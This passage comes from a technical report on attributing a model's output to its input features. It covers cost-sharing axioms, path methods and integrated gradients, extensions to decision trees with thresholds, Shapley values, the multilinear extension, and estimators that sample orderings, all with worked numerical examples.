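The dummy rule leaves only the chains that credit each step to the feature that moved, which give credits of (2, 7) and (6, 3). Suppose feature $j$ rises to some value at a step, and take a cost function that is 1 once $j$ reaches that value and 0 before. Only $j$ affects this cost, so $j$ must get all the credit and the step's label must be $j$. A step that raised two features would need two labels, so no such step can remain. It follows that any rule for splitting ties that is additive, obeys the dummy rule and never gives negative shares of a non-decreasing cost is equivalent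 to breaking the tie by an ordering, or by a weighted average of orderings.

The dummy rule is not always appropriate for sharing costs. Moulin and Vohra point out that rural and urban letters cost the sender the same, although rural ones are more expensive to deliver. There is much less reason to spread credit this way when explaining a model, because a feature that never affects the output does not help explain it.

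### One unit of flow through a grid

Moulin and Vohra also represent the weights as a flow. Picture every input between the baseline and $x$ as a point on a grid, with an arrow wherever one feature can rise by one unit. One unit of water leaves the baseline, divides and rejoins along the arrows, and arrives at $x$, with as much flowing out of each intermediate point as flows in. If $w(z - e_i, z)$ is the amount on the arrow that raises feature $i$ by one unit to reach $z$, the credit under the dummy rule is

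$$A_i = \sum_{z:\, z_i > 0} w(z - e_i, z)\,\bigl[f(z) - f(z - e_i)\bigr].$$

In the running example, let a share $p$ of the flow change $x_1$ first. The arrow that changes $x_1$ while $x_2$ is off carries $p$ and raises the output by 2. The arrow that changes $x_1$ when $x_2$ is already on carries $1 - p$ and raises the output by 6. So $x_1$ receives $2p + 6(1-p)$, and $x_2$ receives $7p + 3(1-p)$. With equal weights, $p = ½$, $x_1$ receives 4 and $x_2$ receives 5.

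No other credits are possible here. Let OR be the function that is 1 if at least one feature is on, and AND the function that is 1 only if both are. The table equals 2 × OR + $x_2$ + 6 × AND. Let $p$ be the credit that $x_1$ gets for OR. Since OR + AND = $x_1 + x_2$ at every corner, additivity and the dummy rule make the credits of $x_1$ for OR and AND add up to 1, so its credit for AND is $1 - p$. The total credit of $x_1$ is therefore $2p + 0 + 6(1-p)$. Credits cannot be negative, so $p$ lies between 0 and 1. Moulin and Vohra's general proof also begins by splitting the cost into functions that take only the values 0 and 1.

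Different weights on the orderings can produce the same flow, and they then give the same credits for every model. With four on/off features a, b, c and d, an equal mixture of the orderings abcd and badc has the same flow as an equal mixture of abdc and bacd, because all four pass through the point where only a and b are on. The weights affect a feature's credit only through how often each set of other features comes before it.

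For quantities that vary continuously, Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, gives a direct proof of the corresponding theorem. Under additivity and the dummy rule, every rule is an average over monotone paths,

$$A_i(x, f) = \int A_i^{\gamma}(x, f)\, d\mu^x(\gamma),$$

where $\mu^x$ is a probability distribution over the monotone paths from zero to $x$. It can change with $x$ but not with $f$. The average may involve infinitely many paths, as Friedman notes in a working paper on the same framework.

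The multilinear extension connects the continuous and discrete theorems. Sun and Sundararajan prove that on a multilinear function, every path method gives the same credits as some weighted average of orderings. For example, the curved path $x_2 = x_1^2$ through the table's extension gives $x_1$ a credit of $2 + 4 \times ⅓ = 3⅓$, the same as the flow gives for $p = ⅔$.

### Applying the theorems to neural networks

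Sundararajan and colleagues cite Friedman's theorem to claim that, for models, path methods are the only methods that satisfy completeness, linearity (additivity plus scaling), the dummy rule and implementation invariance (the credits depend only on the model's outputs, not on how its code computes them). They justify this by saying that cost sharing is the same problem with the baseline fixed at zero.

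Lundstrom and colleagues object that Friedman's theorem applies only to smooth cost functions that never decrease, with shares that are never negative. A neural network's output can fall when a feature rises, so its credits must be allowed to be negative. Many networks also have kinks. The claim is false if it is read as a claim about averages of monotone paths, and they give a counterexample with $f = x_1x_2$, baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). Their path switches $x_2$ on, then $x_1$ on, then $x_2$ off, which gives feature 1 a credit of 1 and feature 2 a credit of $-1$. This method has all four properties, but no average of monotone paths can give a negative credit here. Additivity and the dummy rule do not exclude this path, which is a detour like the one through C.

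Lundstrom and colleagues fix this by adding a condition called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no feature get negative credit if the output never falls along any monotone path from the baseline to the input. With this condition, every method that is complete and linear and obeys the dummy rule is an average over monotone paths, for any model with continuous first derivatives. The result extends to networks with kinks if almost every path in the average spends no time on the kinks. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later restated the result and made clear that the same weights apply to the kinked networks as to the smooth ones. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether methods without the added condition must be averages over arbitrary paths, including non-monotone ones.

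Sun and Sundararajan had already used a similar condition in a 2011 theorem for multilinear functions. The condition requires that a feature get no negative credit for increasing if its increase never lowers the output. They suspected that Friedman's theorem would carry over to attribution, but did not rely on it.

The repair is short for discrete features because there are no kinks. Take an on/off model with outputs 0 at the baseline, 2 with only $x_1$ on, 3 with only $x_2$ on, and 1 with both on. The cost-sharing theorem does not apply because the output falls when the second feature switches on. Adding $4x_1 + 4x_2$ changes the outputs to 0, 6, 7 and 9, which never fall, so the theorem now applies and gives $x_1$ a credit of $6p + 2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the weight on the ordering that switches $x_1$ on first. The added term contributes 4 to this credit under either ordering. Subtracting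 it leaves $2p - 2(1-p)$, which is the weighted average, with the same weights, of the credits $x_1$ gets in the original model under the two orderings. The same steps work for any finite table of outputs, provided that the attribution method satisfies non-decreasing positivity.

Bahel and Trudeau (2013), in *Consistency requirements and pattern methods in cost sharing problems with technological cooperation*, derive a flow without requiring non-negative shares. They study costs that can fall when a person joins, as when a country lets a pipeline cross its territory, so some shares should be negative. They replace non-negativity with a stronger version of the dummy rule and a requirement that nobody pays less when their own demand becomes more expensive to meet. Together with additivity, these conditions again give one unit of flow, with the same weights for every cost function.

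## Where a jump falls when other features move smoothly

When every feature jumps, moving one jump earlier or later changes the credits only if it changes the order. If even one feature moves smoothly, the time of the jump matters too. For example, the model $f(x, d) = x^2 d$, where $x$ can be any number and $d$ is 0 or 1, outputs 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 1 at the input (1, 1). Suppose $x$ moves from 0 to 1 at constant speed and $d$ jumps from 0 to 1 at time $T$.

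Before $T$ the output stays at 0, so $x$ earns nothing. At time $T$, $x$ equals $T$, and switching $d$ on raises the output from 0 to $T^2$. After that, $x$ earns

$$\int_T^1 2x\,dx = 1 - T^2 .$$

If $d$ jumps at $T$, it gets $T^2$ of the change and $x$ gets $1 - T^2$. For example, $d$ gets 1% if it jumps at 0.1, 25% at 0.5 and 81% at 0.9.

In any model with one smooth feature $x$ and one on/off feature $d$, the credit of $d$ is $f(x(T), 1) - f(x(T), 0)$, the effect of switching $d$ on at the value $x$ has reached at the jump time $T$. If that effect is the same for every $x$, as in $x^2 + d$, the jump time doesn't matter. Otherwise, the choice of $T$ affects how credit is divided between $x$ and $d$.

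The credit $d$ receives depends on $T$ only through the value of $x$ at the jump. If $x$ follows $t^2$ instead of $t$, then $x$ is 0.25 at a jump at $t = 0.5$, and $d$ gets 1/16 instead of ¼. Recording $x$ on a different scale can also change the credit. Suppose $x$ is the radius of a pipe and the data file records the squared radius, $u = x^2$, instead. The model becomes $ud$, $u$ now increases at a constant rate along the straight line, and a jump halfway gives $d$ a credit of ½.

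With two on/off features, both the order and the times of the jumps matter. For $f = x d_1 d_2$, if $d_1$ jumps at 0.4 and $d_2$ at 0.7, the output stays at 0 until 0.7, so $d_2$ gets 0.7, $x$ gets 0.3 and $d_1$ gets nothing. Delaying $d_1$ to 0.6 changes nothing, but delaying it to 0.8 gives it 0.8 and leaves $d_2$ with nothing.

Game theorists found the same problem in voting. *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players* (Neyman, 2001) gives the example of a company with a few major stockholders and an "ocean" of minor ones. Suppose one stockholder owns 40% of the shares, the ocean owns 60%, and a motion needs half the votes. If the large stockholder joins before a sixth of the ocean has, the motion still falls short, so joining adds nothing. Joining after five sixths of the ocean also adds nothing, because the motion has already passed. Anywhere in between, the large stockholder decides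 the vote and gets all the credit.

Hart (1973), in *Values of Mixed Games*, proved that the usual conditions on a division of credit do not determine when the large players join. If each large player joins at a random point in the ocean of small players, every continuous probability distribution for that point gives a rule that is linear, symmetric and complete, and that assigns no negative shares when the total never falls as players join. Without large players, the same conditions leave only one rule on the comparable class of games. Symmetry does not determine when a large player joins because it only requires equal treatment of interchangeable players, and no small player is interchangeable with a large one.

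The attribution method often fixes the jump time $T$ implicitly. In the mixed scheme that Mei and Lin suggest for banks, the discrete changes are players in a Shapley average. If all the smooth inputs form one more player, each discrete change happens either before any of them has moved or after all of them have, so $T$ is 0 or 1. For $x^2d$, the average then gives $d$ a credit of ½, whereas averaging uniformly over all jump times gives ⅓.

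### Models with sudden steps

Some models determine the jump time themselves. A decision tree tests an input's features one at a time against thresholds until it reaches a leaf that holds the output. The thresholds cut the input space into rectangular cells, and the output is constant within each cell. The output's gradient is therefore zero or undefined everywhere, as with the step functions described earlier. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) state in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that integrated gradients does not apply to tree ensembles.

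*Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to such models. Merrill and Ward's team worked at a company that built credit-scoring software, and US lenders must explain their decisions. The company's models often combined trees with neural networks, or passed a tree ensemble's output through a smooth curve to rank applicants.

They start with a step in one feature, such as in a model that outputs 1 if $x_1 > 0.5$ and 0 otherwise, and replace it with a steep ramp that depends only on $x_1$. Integrated gradients works on the ramp and attributes the whole rise to $x_1$, however steep the ramp is and whatever the other features do. As the ramp gets steeper, it approaches the step, so $x_1$ should get the whole step as well.

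Some ramps approach the same step but also depend on $x_2$ very close to the point (0.5, 0.5). With such ramps, $x_2$ can receive half the credit along the diagonal at every steepness. The step itself does not depend on $x_2$, so the dummy rule excludes these ramps.

For a whole model, the method follows the straight line from baseline $x'$ to input $x$. The line crosses a threshold $\theta$ of feature $i$ at

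$$\alpha = \frac{\theta - x'_i}{x_i - x'_i} .$$

At each crossing, the method credits the feature whose threshold the line crosses with the output just after the crossing minus the output just before. Between crossings, it integrates gradients as usual. To compute the two outputs, Merrill and colleagues hold the smooth part of the input at the crossing point and evaluate the trees at the midpoints of the stretches on either side. The trees' outputs are constant along each stretch, so any other point in it would give the same result.

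For example, let the output be $x_1^2$ if $x_2 > 0.5$ and 0 otherwise, and take the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). At $\alpha = 0.5$ the output jumps from 0 to 0.25. This jump is attributed to $x_2$, and the later increase of 0.75 to $x_1$. The function $x^2d$ gives the same split for $T = 0.5$, but here the threshold sets the time of the jump. This is reasonable for a quantity such as income, since the model does respond when income passes the threshold.

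### When the line crosses several thresholds at once

Suppose a tree outputs 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ both exceed 0.5, and 0 otherwise, and the baseline is (0, 0). The straight line to (1, 1) crosses both thresholds at $\alpha = 0.5$. The line to (1, 0.8) crosses the threshold of $x_1$ at $\alpha = 0.5$, which doesn't change the output, and then the threshold of $x_2$ at $\alpha = 0.625$, where the output rises to 1. So $x_2$ gets all the credit at (1, 0.8), and $x_1$ gets all of it at (0.8, 1).

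At (1, 1), each feature gets ½. Merrill and colleagues derive the rule for such corners, where two thresholds cross and four cells meet, from the axioms, one cell at a time. If a model outputs 1 in the cell past both thresholds and 0 elsewhere, each feature gets ½ by symmetry and completeness. Suppose a second model outputs 1 only in the cell past the threshold of $x_1$ but not that of $x_2$. The sum of the two models outputs 1 whenever $x_1$ is past its threshold, whatever $x_2$ is, so $x_1$ must get 1 and $x_2$ must get 0 for the sum. Subtracting the first model's credits leaves ½ for $x_1$ and $-½$ for $x_2$ in the second model. For the mirror-image cell, $x_1$ gets $-½$ and $x_2$ gets ½.

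Any tree with these two thresholds is a weighted sum of such models. With the outputs of the running table (9 past both thresholds, 2 past that of $x_1$ only, 3 past that of $x_2$ only, 0 past neither), the credits are

$$x_1:\; \tfrac{9}{2} + \tfrac{2}{2} - \tfrac{3}{2} = 4, \qquad x_2:\; \tfrac{9}{2} - \tfrac{2}{2} + \tfrac{3}{2} = 5 .$$

These are the averages over the two orders of crossing. For $k$ thresholds the same argument gives the Shapley formula over the $2^k$ surrounding cells. Equivalently, one can nudge each feature slightly to one side of its threshold or the other and use the outputs at the nudged points. Neyman describes a similar method for games whose payoff has kinks, where the value formula uses small perturbations of the diagonal.

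The path can also begin or end on a corner, for instance when an all-zero baseline meets several splits at zero. A path through a corner consists of one path that ends there and another that starts there. Since reversing a path must flip the sign of every credit, each of the two gets half the weight of the cells beside the line.

The corner rule is sensible at the corner, but the credits change abruptly around it. With $x_1$ fixed at 1, raising $x_2$ from 0.8 to 1 cuts the credit of $x_2$ from 1 to ½, and raising it to 1.2 cuts the credit to 0. The output stays at 1 throughout. Sundararajan and Najmi define a property called demand monotonicity, which excludes such drops. It requires that raising a feature not lower its credit if the output never falls as that feature rises. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) treats the property as special to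 the Shapley value computed from a baseline, which gives each feature ½ for all of these inputs.

Credits can also change abruptly when the model has no steps. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to whichever feature is smaller at the input, so the credit switches from $x_2$ to $x_1$ when the input moves from (1, 0.99) to (1, 1.01). Lundstrom and colleagues prove more generally that kinks can make the credits change without any fixed limit on the rate, but that if a model's gradient changes at a limited rate, so do its credits.

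Sundararajan and colleagues consider it somewhat subjective whether to give all the credit to the smaller feature or split it equally. If a lender requires both an income and a credit score above a threshold, it makes some sense to credit the requirement that the applicant met by the smaller margin. But two nearly identical applicants can then get opposite explanations.

### Finding the crossings in a tree

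To apply the method to a tree, a program must find where the line crosses the thresholds that matter. Ward and colleagues give a recursive procedure for finding these crossings.

1. Start at the top of the tree with the whole line, from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$.
2. At a test of feature $i$ against $\theta$, compute feature $i$ at both ends of the current stretch.
3. If both ends pass or both fail the test, follow that branch with the same stretch.
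4. Otherwise cut the stretch at the crossing point. Follow the earlier part down its branch first, then the later part down the other.
5. At a leaf, record the leaf's output, the end of the stretch and the feature that caused the cut.

For the input (1, 0.8), if the tree from the last example tests $x_1$ first, the program cuts the line at 0.5. The earlier part reaches a leaf with output 0. The later part reaches the test of $x_2$, and $x_2$ rises from 0.4 to 0.8 there, so the program cuts again at 0.625. In order along the line, the recorded outputs are 0, 0 and 1, and the only rise belongs to $x_2$.

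The program never enters branches that the line misses. In the worst case it visits every leaf, so its running time grows with the size of the trees, not the number of orderings. The program can treat the trees in a plain sum separately, but if the output is a probability computed from that sum, the size of each step depends on the other trees' outputs at that point on the line. The program must then merge the lists of crossings from all the trees, which takes time proportional to the number of crossings times the logarithm of the number of trees.

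The published procedure omits simultaneous crossings. To handle them, it would have to follow both branches whenever a crossing point repeats. On the input (1, 1), the later part of the straight line starts with $x_2$ exactly at 0.5, which already counts as past the threshold, so the program never records a crossing for $x_2$ and gives all the credit to $x_1$. A tree that tests $x_2$ first computes the same function but gives all the credit to $x_2$. Three lines of the printed pseudocode also appear to be wrong. Two of them interpolate from the input back to the baseline, and the third sends the later part of a divided segment down the same branch as the earlier part.

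Merrill and colleagues include corners in their general algorithm, but report that at most a few crossings in a thousand in their studies involved more than one threshold. That is plausible for incomes and account balances, which take many different values.

The paper's experiments provide little evidence about whether the credits are right. One experiment added a third feature to a two-feature classification problem and trained tree ensembles on it. The third feature got no credit when it was noise, some when it was a mixture of noise and the answer, and all of it when it was the answer. Any complete method that ignores unused features should do much the same. In another experiment, the points came from two overlapping ovals, and the method's credits separated the two ovals and the overlap more cleanly than those of TreeExplainer, which computes Shapley values for trees. But nobody knows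 the correct credits for that problem, so the cleaner separation is only weak evidence that the method's credits are right.

### What the uniqueness theorem requires

Merrill and colleagues prove that theirs is the only method that satisfies a list of axioms, for any model whose steps all lie at thresholds of single features. A step at $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ is outside the theorem. The list starts with completeness, linearity, the dummy rule and symmetry, and adds four more:

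- Strong symmetry: if two features trade places in the model, they trade credits. This applies when the model is continuous between the two inputs.
- Insensitivity to remote change: changing the model away from the path does not change any credit.
- Insensitivity to constant variables: a feature with the same value in the baseline and the input gets nothing.
- Reflexivity: exchanging the baseline and the input flips the sign of every credit.

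The second of these excludes averaging over orderings, because the orderings pass through corners far from the line. The third excludes the detour that Lundstrom and colleagues used as a counterexample, in which a feature switches on and off again and receives negative credit.

However, none of the axioms requires the path to be a straight line. The axiom about remote change refers to a path, so someone must choose the path first. For smooth models, other paths also satisfy all the axioms. One such path moves every feature at the same speed in its own units, with the shorter trips centred in the middle of the period. Features with equal values move together, reversing the trip retraces the same route, and constant features do not move. This path is not a straight line unless all the features have equally far to go.

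The proof relies on the uniqueness of integrated gradients for smooth models, but Lundstrom and colleagues point out that other single paths satisfying the 2017 axioms are easy to construct. The theorem is therefore best read as a result about steps, showing that once the straight line is chosen, there is only one way to extend it to trees. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik, who all co-wrote the 2019 paper, later judged that uniqueness claims are irrelevant to most applications of machine learning and that the choice of path is what matters.

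### On/off features in a tree

Ward and colleagues also claim that, when a tree models features that are truly discrete, the straight-line method recovers the Shapley value. That depends on where the thresholds lie. A tree can use any threshold between 0 and 1 to separate "off" from "on", and every choice gives the same outputs on valid inputs.

Suppose a tree reproduces the running table. If both thresholds are at the same value, such as 0.5, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) crosses them together and the credits are 4 and 5, which are the Shapley values. With thresholds at 0.3 for $x_1$ and 0.6 for $x_2$, the line crosses the $x_1$ threshold first, and the credits are 2 and 7. Swapping the thresholds gives 6 and 3. The credits match the Shapley values when every threshold lies at the same fraction of the way from baseline to input, and they can differ otherwise.

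The credits can fall outside the range that orderings allow when a tree uses a different threshold for $x_2$ in each branch. For example, a tree might test $x_1$ at 0.3, then test $x_2$ at 0.2 if $x_1$ is off and at 0.6 if $x_1$ is on. Along the diagonal, the output rises to 3 at 0.2, falls to 2 at 0.3 when the path enters the other branch, and rises to 9 at 0.6. So $x_2$ gets 10 and $x_1$ gets $-1$, although switching $x_1$ on raises the output by 2 or 6 in the table.

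Thresholds are usually placed halfway between neighbouring values in the training data, which puts every on/off threshold at 0.5. The claim is then true, but all the on/off features that change do so at the same point, which is the case the tree-walking procedure omits. Twenty such features make a corner with about a million cells, so the straight line does not avoid the computation it was meant to avoid.

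Other algorithms, such as extremely randomised trees, draw candidate thresholds at random. Merrill and colleagues tested their method partly on such trees, using data on forest cover with on/off features for soil type, so the credits of the soil types depended partly on the random draws. Averaging over many trees reduces this dependence. If the three thresholds in the tree above are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the expected credits are again 4 and 5.

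The same arbitrariness affects how credit is divided between smooth and on/off features. Suppose a model outputs $x^2$ when $d$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$ and 0 otherwise. The straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) then gives $d$ a credit of $\theta^2$, which is 0.09 for $\theta = 0.3$ and 0.36 for $\theta = 0.6$. The threshold has the same role as $T$ in $x^2d$, and valid inputs provide no evidence about where it should be.

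## Averaging over orderings and jump times

When two orderings divide the same change differently and there is no reason to prefer either, an analyst can average them. In the running table, $x_1$ gets a credit of 2 and $x_2$ gets 7 if $x_1$ jumps first, while $x_1$ gets 6 and $x_2$ gets 3 if $x_2$ jumps first. The equal average gives $x_1$ a credit of 4 and $x_2$ 5. This average is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members.

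For $n$ features, let $S_i^{\pi}$ be the set of features that jump before feature $i$ in the ordering $\pi$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[f(S_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - f(S_i^{\pi})\bigr].$$

Many orderings put the same set $S$ before feature $i$. If $S$ has $s$ members, they can arrive in $s!$ orders and the features after $i$ in $(n-s-1)!$ orders, so

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i}\frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\bigr].$$

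There is a shorter way to compute the Shapley value when the interactions are known. The output of any model with on/off features is a baseline plus a fixed amount for each group of features that is entirely on. Under any ordering, the last member of a group to switch on is credited with the group's amount. Every member is equally likely to be last, so the Shapley value splits each amount equally within its group. In the running table, the amounts are 2 for $x_1$, 3 for $x_2$ and 4 for the pair, so the credit for $x_1$ is $2 + 4/2 = 4$. *Weighted Proportional Toll Sharing on General Highway Networks* (2026) uses this form to share motorway tolls.

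Shapley proved that the uniform average over orderings is the only rule that is complete, linear and symmetric and obeys the dummy rule. In the running table, the conditions other than symmetry left one free number, the credit $p$ that $x_1$ gets for the OR function. Swapping the two features doesn't change OR, so symmetry sets $p = ½$.

Equal weights are a reasonable default when only the outputs distinguish the features. They are harder to defend when the order of the changes is known. If a bank replaced its model in March and its loan portfolio in June, equal weights give half the total weight to the ordering in which the portfolio changed first.

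### Random jump times

An average over orderings also arises from drawing each feature's jump time at random. To see which average, let each feature $j$ be on with probability $p_j$, independently of the others. The expected output is

$$F(p_1,\dots,p_n) = \sum_{S} f(S)\prod_{j\in S}p_j\prod_{j\notin S}(1-p_j).$$

This is the multilinear extension, which Owen (1972) introduced in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*. In the running table, with $p$ and $q$ as the probabilities that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are on,

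$$F(p,q) = 2p(1-q) + 3(1-p)q + 9pq = 2p + 3q + 4pq .$$

$F$ is linear in each probability, so its slope in $p_i$ is $F$ at $p_i = 1$ minus $F$ at $p_i = 0$. This is the expected effect of switching feature $i$ on while the others are on with their own probabilities. For $x_1$ the slope is $2 + 4q$, which is 2 when $x_2$ is certainly off ($q = 0$) and 6 when $x_2$ is certainly on ($q = 1$).

To derive the expected credit, let feature $i$ jump at a random time $T_i$, and let $P_i(t)$ be the probability that it has jumped by time $t$. Assume the times are independent and have continuous distributions, so ties have probability zero.

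1. Suppose feature $i$ jumps at time $t$. By then each other feature $j$ has jumped with probability $P_j(t)$, independently of the rest.
2. The expected change in output at that jump is therefore the slope of $F$ in $p_i$ at the point $P(t) = (P_1(t),\dots,P_n(t))$.
3. Averaging over the possible values of $t$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[A_i] = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial p_i}\bigl(P(t)\bigr)\,dP_i(t).$$

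This is the path formula from the start of the report, applied to the multilinear extension along the path $P(t)$. The path is monotone because the probability that a feature has jumped never falls. The correspondence also works in reverse, since the coordinates of any continuous monotone path from all zeros to all ones are distribution functions of jump times. So choosing a path through the multilinear extension amounts to choosing independent random jump times. (A staircase belongs here too. If $x_1$ jumps at a uniformly random time in the first half and $x_2$ in the second, the path follows two edges of the square and the credits are 2 and 7.)

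If every feature's jump time is uniform between 0 and 1, then $P_i(t) = t$ and the path is the diagonal. All orderings are then equally likely, so the integral gives the Shapley value. The weights confirm it, because

$$\int_0^1 t^{s}(1-t)^{n-1-s}\,dt = \frac{s!\,(n-1-s)!}{n!}.$$

For $x_1$ in the running table, $\int_0^1 (2+4t)\,dt = 4$. Replacing the uniform distribution with any other that all the features share gives the same value, because it traces the same diagonal at a different speed.

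Different distributions give different credits. Let $P_1(t) = t$ and $P_2(t) = t^2$, so that $x_2$ tends to jump later. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[A_1] = \int_0^1 (2 + 4t^2)\,dt = \tfrac{10}{3}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A_2] = \int_0^1 (3 + 4t)\,2t\,dt = \tfrac{17}{3}.$$

Averaging over the orderings gives the same answer. The probability that $x_1$ jumps before $x_2$ is $\int_0^1 t \cdot 2t\,dt = \tfrac{2}{3}$, so the expected attribution is $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 2 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 6 = \tfrac{10}{3}$ for $x_1$ and $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 7 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 3 = \tfrac{17}{3}$ for $x_2$.

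If $P_i(t) = t^{w_i}$, the probability that feature $i$ is the last of a group to jump is its weight $w_i$ divided by the group's total weight. Each group's amount then splits in proportion to the weights, here 1 to 2, which gives $2 + 4/3$ and $3 + 8/3$. These are the weighted Shapley values. According to a review of *The multilinear extension and the coalition structure value* (1993), Kalai and Samet extended Owen's technique to these values. Some later methods take the weights from data.

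Independent jump times cannot produce every average over orderings. Take three features and an equal mixture of the orderings 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1, in which feature 2 always jumps second. To produce this mixture with independent jump times, feature 2 would have to jump at some moments when feature 1 has certainly jumped and feature 3 certainly has not, and at other moments when the reverse holds. This is impossible, because a feature that has certainly jumped by one moment has also certainly jumped by every later one. The mixture therefore requires averaging two separate paths. With only two features, independent jump times can produce any average over orderings, because they can give any probability that $x_1$ jumps first.

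The same argument covers models that also have smooth features. Suppose $x$ moves along a known route $x(t)$ while an on/off feature $d$ jumps at a random time with distribution function $P$. The expected credits are the path credits of

$$F(x,q) = (1-q)\,f(x,0) + q\,f(x,1)$$

along the route $(x(t), P(t))$. For $f = x^2d$, this extension is $x^2q$. A uniform jump time gives $d$ a credit of $\int_0^1 t^2\,dt = ⅓$, which is the average of the credit $T^2$ over all jump times $T$. If instead $P(t) = t^2$, $d$ gets $\int_0^1 t^2 \cdot 2t\,dt = ½$. Randomising the jump time therefore replaces the choice of a moment with the choice of a distribution, and the answer still depends on it.

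A point on the path $P(t)$ differs from a halfway input in ordinary integrated gradients. At $p = q = ½$, the multilinear extension of the table is 3.5, the average of the four outputs 0, 2, 3 and 9, and computing it never requires running the model on half a word. A neural network's output halfway between two embeddings is a different number, which takes one model call. For a 20-word sentence, the multilinear extension at a single point is an average over about a million masked sentences, so in practice it has to be estimated by sampling.

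### When the straight line gives the same credits

Integrated gradients follows one straight line through the model's inputs, while the Shapley value averages over $n!$ staircase paths. Sun and Sundararajan showed that the two methods give the same credits for every baseline and every input if the model is the sum of a multilinear function and an additive one. No other model whose derivatives are smooth enough for the area rule has this property.

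Their opening example is a firm that buys a good abroad. Its spending is the amount bought times the foreign price times the exchange rate. The amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the slope at the final point gives credits of 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5 instead of the actual increase of 86. Because the product is multilinear, the straight line and the average over the six orderings give the same credits, about 8.6 to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate.

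To prove that no other model works, Sun and Sundararajan start with two features, where the straight-line path is the diagonal of a rectangle. The two methods agree on the rectangle only if the mixed derivative has the same total above the diagonal as below it. If the rectangle is cut into quarters, the two quarters that the diagonal crosses must each have equal totals on either side of the diagonal, because each is a smaller version of the same problem. The mixed derivative must therefore have equal totals over the top-left and bottom-right quarters. By repeating this comparison for a chain of shifted rectangles, they show that the mixed derivative has equal totals over small rectangles far apart. It must then be constant, so the function is a multiple of $x_1x_2$ plus a function of each feature.

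The argument requires the average over orderings and the straight-line path to give the same attributions for every pair of endpoints. The two can agree at every input for one baseline and still differ for another. For $f = x_1^2x_2^2$ and baseline (0, 0), both methods give each feature half the output at every input. But from (1, 0) to (2, 1), where the output rises from 0 to 4, the average over orderings gives $x_2$ a credit of 2.5 and the straight line gives it 2.83.

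Ward and colleagues prove a special case that is useful in practice. If a model contains only functions of single features and products of two features, the straight line's credits equal the average of the credits from any ordering and its reverse, such as 5, 3, 8, 2 and 2, 8, 3, 5. The staircases for the two orderings lie on opposite sides of the straight line and sweep out equal areas, so their deviations from its credits cancel. Since every ordering can be paired with its reverse, the straight line also matches the average over all orderings.

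A typical neural network, as a function of its embeddings, is outside the class the theorem covers, so its integrated gradients are not Shapley values, even though both are complete and treat interchangeable features alike. To get Shapley values from a straight line, one has to build the multilinear extension and integrate its gradient along that line.

### Estimating the average from sampled orderings

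The exact average over orderings requires up to $2^n$ model outputs. The usual alternative is to draw orderings at random, compute the credits under each one and average them. An ordering of $n$ features needs $n + 1$ model calls, one for the baseline and one after each jump. All orderings share the calls for the baseline and the full input, so 1,000 orderings of a 20-word sentence need about 19,000 calls, instead of up to about a million for the exact average.

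The mean over randomly sampled orderings is correct on average, and its typical error is the standard deviation of a feature's credit across orderings divided by the square root of the number sampled. In the running table, the credit of $x_1$ is 2 or 6 with equal probability, so its standard deviation is 2. The typical error is therefore 0.2 with 100 orderings and 0.1 with 400. According to *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026), the number of orderings needed to keep all $n$ errors below a given limit grows only with the logarithm of $n$, though each ordering gets longer as $n$ grows.

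Completeness does not help to detect sampling error, because the credits under each ordering sum exactly to the change in output, and so do the mean credits, however few orderings are sampled. The spread of the sampled credits is a better guide to its size. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, derived the limiting distributions of the errors for two common estimators. In an example with four features, the predicted errors were already accurate at 256 samples.

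They also proved a claim that appeared without a published proof in the manual of SHAP, a popular software tool for computing Shapley values. If a model has no interactions among three or more features, averaging the attributions from one ordering and its reverse gives the exact Shapley values. For each pair of features, one of the two orderings puts $j$ before $k$ and the other puts $k$ before $j$. Each feature therefore receives the pair's mixed difference in one ordering and half of it in the average, which is its Shapley share. In the running table, averaging (2, 7) and (6, 3) gives (4, 5).

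When three features interact, averaging an ordering with its reverse need not give the Shapley value. For $f = x_1x_2x_3$, the ordering 1, 2, 3 gives all the credit to $x_3$, and its reverse gives it all to $x_1$. The average credits are ½, 0 and ½, while the Shapley value is ⅓ each. If two such pairs of orderings give different averages, the model must have an interaction among at least three features, and checking this takes little compute.

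Mayer and Wüthrich use an example with five features to show how an error stays confined to the features that cause it. The first two features interact only with each other, and the last three enter through an exponential function. One ordering and its reverse gave exact credits for the first two features.

| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact Shapley value | −0.82 | −0.18 | −1.11 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
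| One ordering and its reverse | −0.82 | −0.18 | −1.55 | 1.48 | 0.34 |

The last three credits are far off individually, but they sum to the correct total of 0.27. This holds whenever a model is a sum of parts that share no features, because no jump in one part can change the output of another.

KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by a weighted linear regression on the outputs for random subsets of features, lacks this property and missed the first two credits in the same example. However, it needs fewer model calls per sample: two for a subset and its complement, compared with about $2n$ for an ordering and its reverse. On a model with ten features, orderings had the smaller error per sample, but the regression had the smaller error per model call.

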